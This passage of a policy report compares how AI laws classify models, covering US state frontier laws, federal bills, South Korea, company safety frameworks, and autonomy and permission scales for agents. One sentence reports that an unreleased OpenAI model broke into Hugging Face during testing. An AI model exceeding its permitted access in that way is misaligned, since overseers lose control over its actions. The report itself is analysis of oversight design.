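Congress is considering other triggers. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, it incorporated the main elements of the state laws and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's coverage would depend on substantial investment in AI research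 and development, and that duties would increase with the developer's size. Those duties would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

A spending test would cover a developer that trains a dangerous model with little computation, but also a company that spends heavily and produces nothing dangerous. Accountants can check spending more easily than outsiders can check training computation, but the accountants would first have to agree on what counts as AI research. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

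The federal government has also acted on a capability without defining a class. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Mythos, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive blocking foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Naming individual models is precise and quick, but developers cannot know in advance whether their next model will be affected.

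South Korea combines the European and American approaches. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a class of "high-impact" AI for listed uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. It also imposes safety duties on systems whose training computation reaches a threshold that the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations, with further conditions about how advanced and how consequential the system is. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks over the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

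Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 does not divide AI models into classes and sets no penalties. It relies on government advice and companies' cooperation, so a model's classification has no consequences under the law for a Japanese company.

### Why these triggers

CSIS argues that the laws resemble one another because the same people worked on them, not because American states simply copied Brussels. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the Code of Practice's section on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Many campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. One of the two CSIS authors now advises a political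 group in the European Parliament, so she had little reason to play down Europe's influence.

The wording of the laws supports CSIS on the main point, though lists of participants can't prove who persuaded whom. The state laws share long passages with one another and a key phrase with Biden's order, but none of them uses the EU's term "systemic risk" or its 10^25 threshold. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three state laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set". *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's quick alignment with California a "Sacramento Effect".

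Access to rule-makers therefore explains a good deal, particularly about what the laws require. Anthropic supported SB 53 as a bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the law requires much of what the company already did. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly finds that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. But access doesn't decide every dispute. Bengio wanted outsiders to evaluate the models, and legislators in California and New York removed that requirement from their bills after industry opposed it, although Illinois kept an audit requirement. No company got its own tiers into a statute, even though several had excellent access. Each would presumably have objected to a law that adopted a competitor's tiers.

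States adopted the American compute figure because it was the first in official use, and they kept it even though Biden's order had called for a better one. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then produced a "lock-in effect", because other states moved quickly towards its text once California had settled on it. Being first explains less about the companies' scales. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels came first, but legislators adopted the idea of a published framework with thresholds and not the levels themselves.

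Legal authority does not fully explain why the states use the same figure. The federal order had lost its force before any of the three states passed its law, and California has no power over New York or Illinois. The figure remained a focal point because a new law could use it without reopening the argument about where to draw the line. Developers also gain from a single definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as, in effect, a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

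Fit to the legal question explains the EU's classes well, since one set protects job applicants and patients and another covers models that could cause harm on a large scale. In the state laws, the main question is who should have to write a safety framework. A company's size is a reasonable basis for deciding that, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General propose a way to deal with risky smaller developers, although the legislature would still have had to authorise any extension of the law. The final version dropped this provision.

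Of the five explanations, only ease of verification has explicit support in SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test could be simpler, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

Revenue meets these tests fairly well, because accountants already measure it. Training computation meets the first, since a developer has to plan and pay for the computing before training begins. It does badly on the last, because the state can't look up a training run in a public record, and even CSIS had to rely on estimates to count the models above the threshold.

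## The dispute over whether AI should settle on one scale

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to write thresholds for dangerous abilities but let them choose the wording, so each company still has its own scale. Researchers and the companies disagree about whether a shared scale is needed and what it should measure. One proposal copies the levels of driving automation, and another began as a criticism of them.

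### The case for a common standard soon

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards, including the one for medical devices. They found that the frameworks often don't define risk, justify their thresholds or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. If two developers each announce that a model is below their threshold, a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous.

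Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to tie every threshold to severity and likelihood, so that readers can compare tiers with different names without everyone having to adopt one developer's levels. Suppose one company's top tier begins at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a rival's begins at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one that kills 50,000. The first threshold works out to one expected death a year and the second to five.

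Supporters also argue that without common rules, a country with strict ones may lose business to a laxer neighbour and feel pressure to relax them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes companies and countries as running a race without rules, and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and closer alignment of tests between countries.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes common duties for every developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of its risk report. Because companies might shop for a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones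 at random. Anthropic also argues that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures, which would stop harmonisation from lowering standards.

Anthropic's proposal would still let developers write their own safety frameworks. It would standardise the list of dangers, the reports and the outside checks, and might add a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheaper to train. The company warned that "the cost of waiting for perfect policy is having none" during a critical period. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role.

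An early standard could easily be a bad one. Ziosi and colleagues concede that the existing standards are abstract and were not written with general-purpose AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and some IEC standards can go twelve years without a review. The general standards also omit some practices that developers already follow, such as explicit procedures for reporting serious incidents. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a model makes an attack a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 event, and a common format wouldn't change that. Matching tiers could therefore make two guesses look like comparable measurements.

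### The case for several schemes while measurement is poor

Williams and Freund think the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach". They doubt today's frameworks will remain adequate as AI's abilities and risks grow, and they approve of Anthropic's willingness to keep changing its own framework.

Anthropic's record on measurement supports the case against settling on one scale. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold from the policy. If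 the whole industry had adopted the threshold, every developer and any regulator relying on it would have had the same difficulty.

Separate schemes also let developers copy whatever works. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at comparable cost. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this kind of pressure a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. That may be true, but he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures.

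A race to the top can be slow. The LessWrong post *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. A developer can release several models in that time, and the most careless one has the least reason to join in. Williams and Freund also recognise the conflict of interest when a company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They fear that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

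They warn against settling the content of the frameworks early, but they don't oppose regulation. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for it, because the company says its problem is that rivals don't have to follow the same rules. A law could require outside testing of every large developer while leaving the thresholds open, so their position is compatible with much of Anthropic's proposal. Their position conflicts more directly with any plan to write one company's tiers, or an average of several, into a standard.

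### An autonomy scale for agents

If an AI agent causes harm, a court usually has to decide who failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the software plans its own steps and several companies built parts of it. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the German think tank interface, proposes a five-level scale to help courts and insurers. Its main principle, that liability should follow control, comes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer compensates the victim of a self-driving car promptly and then claims the money back from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the authorised company answer for driving offences.

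The scale is based on how broad an agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how much of the outside world the agent can reach. The table applies it to an invented case in which a shop's purchasing agent orders 10,000 kettles instead of 100. Strict liability means someone has to pay even if they took reasonable care.

| Level | Kind of agent | The shop's agent | Who would mainly be liable | Strict liability |
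|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Narrow tasks, close oversight | Drafts orders that the owner checks and sends | The user | Unlikely |
| 3 | More capable, but the user is still in charge | Places orders after the owner approves each payment | The user, perhaps with a share for developers | Unlikely |
| 4 | Open-ended goals, with built-in checks | Buys from approved suppliers up to a spending limit | Increasingly the developers | Depends on the checks |
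| 5 | Open-ended goals and access, little human intervention | Finds suppliers and pays from the shop's account | Mostly the developers | Possible |

The brief is unclear about who is responsible at Level 3. Its summary has responsibility starting to shift to developers there, but its analysis keeps users responsible through that level. "Developers" covers both the company that built the model and those that connected it to other software. Soder and colleagues would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that victims don't have to work out whose component failed.

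The shop owner would still bear some liability at level 5. Otherwise people might carelessly use very autonomous agents, knowing that somebody else would pay for the damage. Soder and colleagues therefore want users to take care in choosing an agent and deciding to use it. They also hope heavier liability at level 5 would encourage developers to build in approval steps and offer agents at level 3 or 4.

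But that incentive could backfire. A developer could add a confirmation button, call the agent level 3 and leave the liability with an owner who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, and this one would be very easy to make. Carmakers can use the level 2 label in much the same way, and research on drivers suggests that people are bad at supervising a machine that is usually right. A court would have to ask whether the owner could realistically have caught the mistake, which the level doesn't show.

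The British precedent is also weaker than it looks. Soder and colleagues say that the two acts use a classification based on levels of autonomy, but the 2024 act relies on a single self-driving test, which a public authority applies before drivers may stop watching the road. They acknowledge that nobody gives agents a comparable "seal of approval", so a shop owner has to rely on what the developer says, that the act was too new for much evidence of its effects, and that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure an agent's autonomy.

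### Separating ability from permission

Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil object that scales modelled on the driving levels mix up what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, therefore rate each agent separately for capability and autonomy, and its capability rating sets the highest autonomy the company may allow.

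| Capability | What the agent can do | Highest permission | The person's role at that permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called | A1 | Carries out the task, using the agent as a tool |
| C2 | Reason and give advice | A2 | Gives instructions, decides and acts |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to finish a set task | A3 | Supervises the agent's actions |
| C4 | Carry out open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Sets goals and limits beforehand |
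| C5 | Run a whole operation and adapt | A5 | Sets policy only |

The reviewers first rate the agent's capability and then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level. If it isn't, they choose a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil has deployed an agent that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its components are each at C3, but together they can plan a whole repair, so the system is at C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Another system answers engineers' questions about some 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrongly sized pump is hard to correct once it is in a well. These cases illustrate the method well, but without a comparison group they can't show that it prevents accidents.

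Zheng and colleagues describe a company procedure, but a legislature could borrow their idea and attach duties to the permission, for example by requiring an operator to get approval before running any agent at A4 in a chemical plant. Transport law often works this way. An airline crew may be able to land in fog but still needs authorisation, and a drone enters a stricter category when its pilot can no longer see it. Officials could check a permission against written approvals and software settings, and a new model would not by itself make the definitions obsolete.

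However, a criminal with a stolen model will ignore the permitted level, and the model itself may exceed it, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. The law would therefore still need some rule about what models are able to do. Even within a company, the method needs a capability rating to set the permitted level, so the problem of measuring capability remains. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how much ratings vary between reviewers.

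### How far the driving precedent carries over

J3016 covers one task, driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told SAE International that it tried to keep the document at a "Constitution" level and let other groups write detailed definitions consistent with it. That works because people broadly agree on what driving involves. A general-purpose model has no equivalent task, and its abilities change when somebody connects it to a browser or a bank account. A common scale is more feasible for a single function. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, classifies only the choice and engagement of targets. In AI, the closest thing to a common scale is probably the developers' thresholds for biological weapons, but even those differ on who gets the help and how much harm must follow.

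The driving levels also depend on who provides the fallback. Soder and colleagues ask what the equivalent should be for agents and leave the question open. Zheng and colleagues offer reversibility as a partial answer. A supervisor can undo a coding agent's change to a program, but not necessarily a command an agent has sent to a chemical plant. A scale based on the person's role could therefore suit agents whose work someone can watch and reverse. It is much less useful for a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, because nobody can take over once the user has read the answer.

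Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the analogy. SAE's levels depend on the maker's intentions, which is tolerable because carmakers and nearly all drivers want the car to arrive safely. No AI developer intends its model to help a terrorist, so classifying models by intended use would rate them all harmless. The class has to depend on what a determined person could get the model to do after trying to defeat its safeguards. Experience with cars is therefore more relevant to liability for an agent's mistakes than to thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Even for agents, the rule "less control, less liability" needs an exception for a fraudster who launches a level 5 agent and lets it choose the victims.

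### Four editions and nine versions

SAE International's scale and Anthropic's policy change at very different speeds. The table shows how many versions each organization had published by December 2026.

| | J3016 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | January 2014 | September 2023 |
| Current version | April 2021 | July 2026 |
| Number of versions | 4 | 9 |
| Average time between versions | 29 months | 4 months |

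The count slightly exaggerates the difference, since some of Anthropic's revisions were small. Version 2.2 changed a footnote about insiders, and version 3.2 gave the trust that helps oversee the company a say in choosing outside reviewers. But the other six all changed how the policy defines a threshold or a class. J3016 has kept its six levels, though some boundaries between them have moved.

If a legislature had written Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels into law at the end of 2023, citing that fixed edition, the law would within a year have classified models by a scheme Anthropic had abandoned. If the law had instead cited whichever edition was current, Anthropic could have changed its competitors' legal duties about every four months. A 120-day official review of each change, as in the House vehicle-safety bill, would hardly help. Anthropic's versions have come 128 days apart on average,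 so officials would barely finish reviewing one before the next arrived.

Anthropic can revise its policy this quickly partly because nobody else has to agree, whereas SAE now revises J3016 jointly with ISO. A common scale for AI developers would probably change more slowly, because each revision would need the consent of companies with different products and different views of the danger. Williams and Freund's warning therefore applies most strongly to a detailed common scale. A standard that fixed only the kinds of danger, the form of the reports and the outside checks would need revising less often.

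Some of the institutions that could support a common standard are already taking shape. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Three companies could probably agree faster than an ISO committee, but they might also write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. In October 2026 the White House and several developers released a voluntary joint commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions about governance unanswered.

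Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, prefers to start with practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to work out good methods with developers, which could later inform formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements. The grades of automation for trains also began in practice and became a formal standard before they reached EU law.
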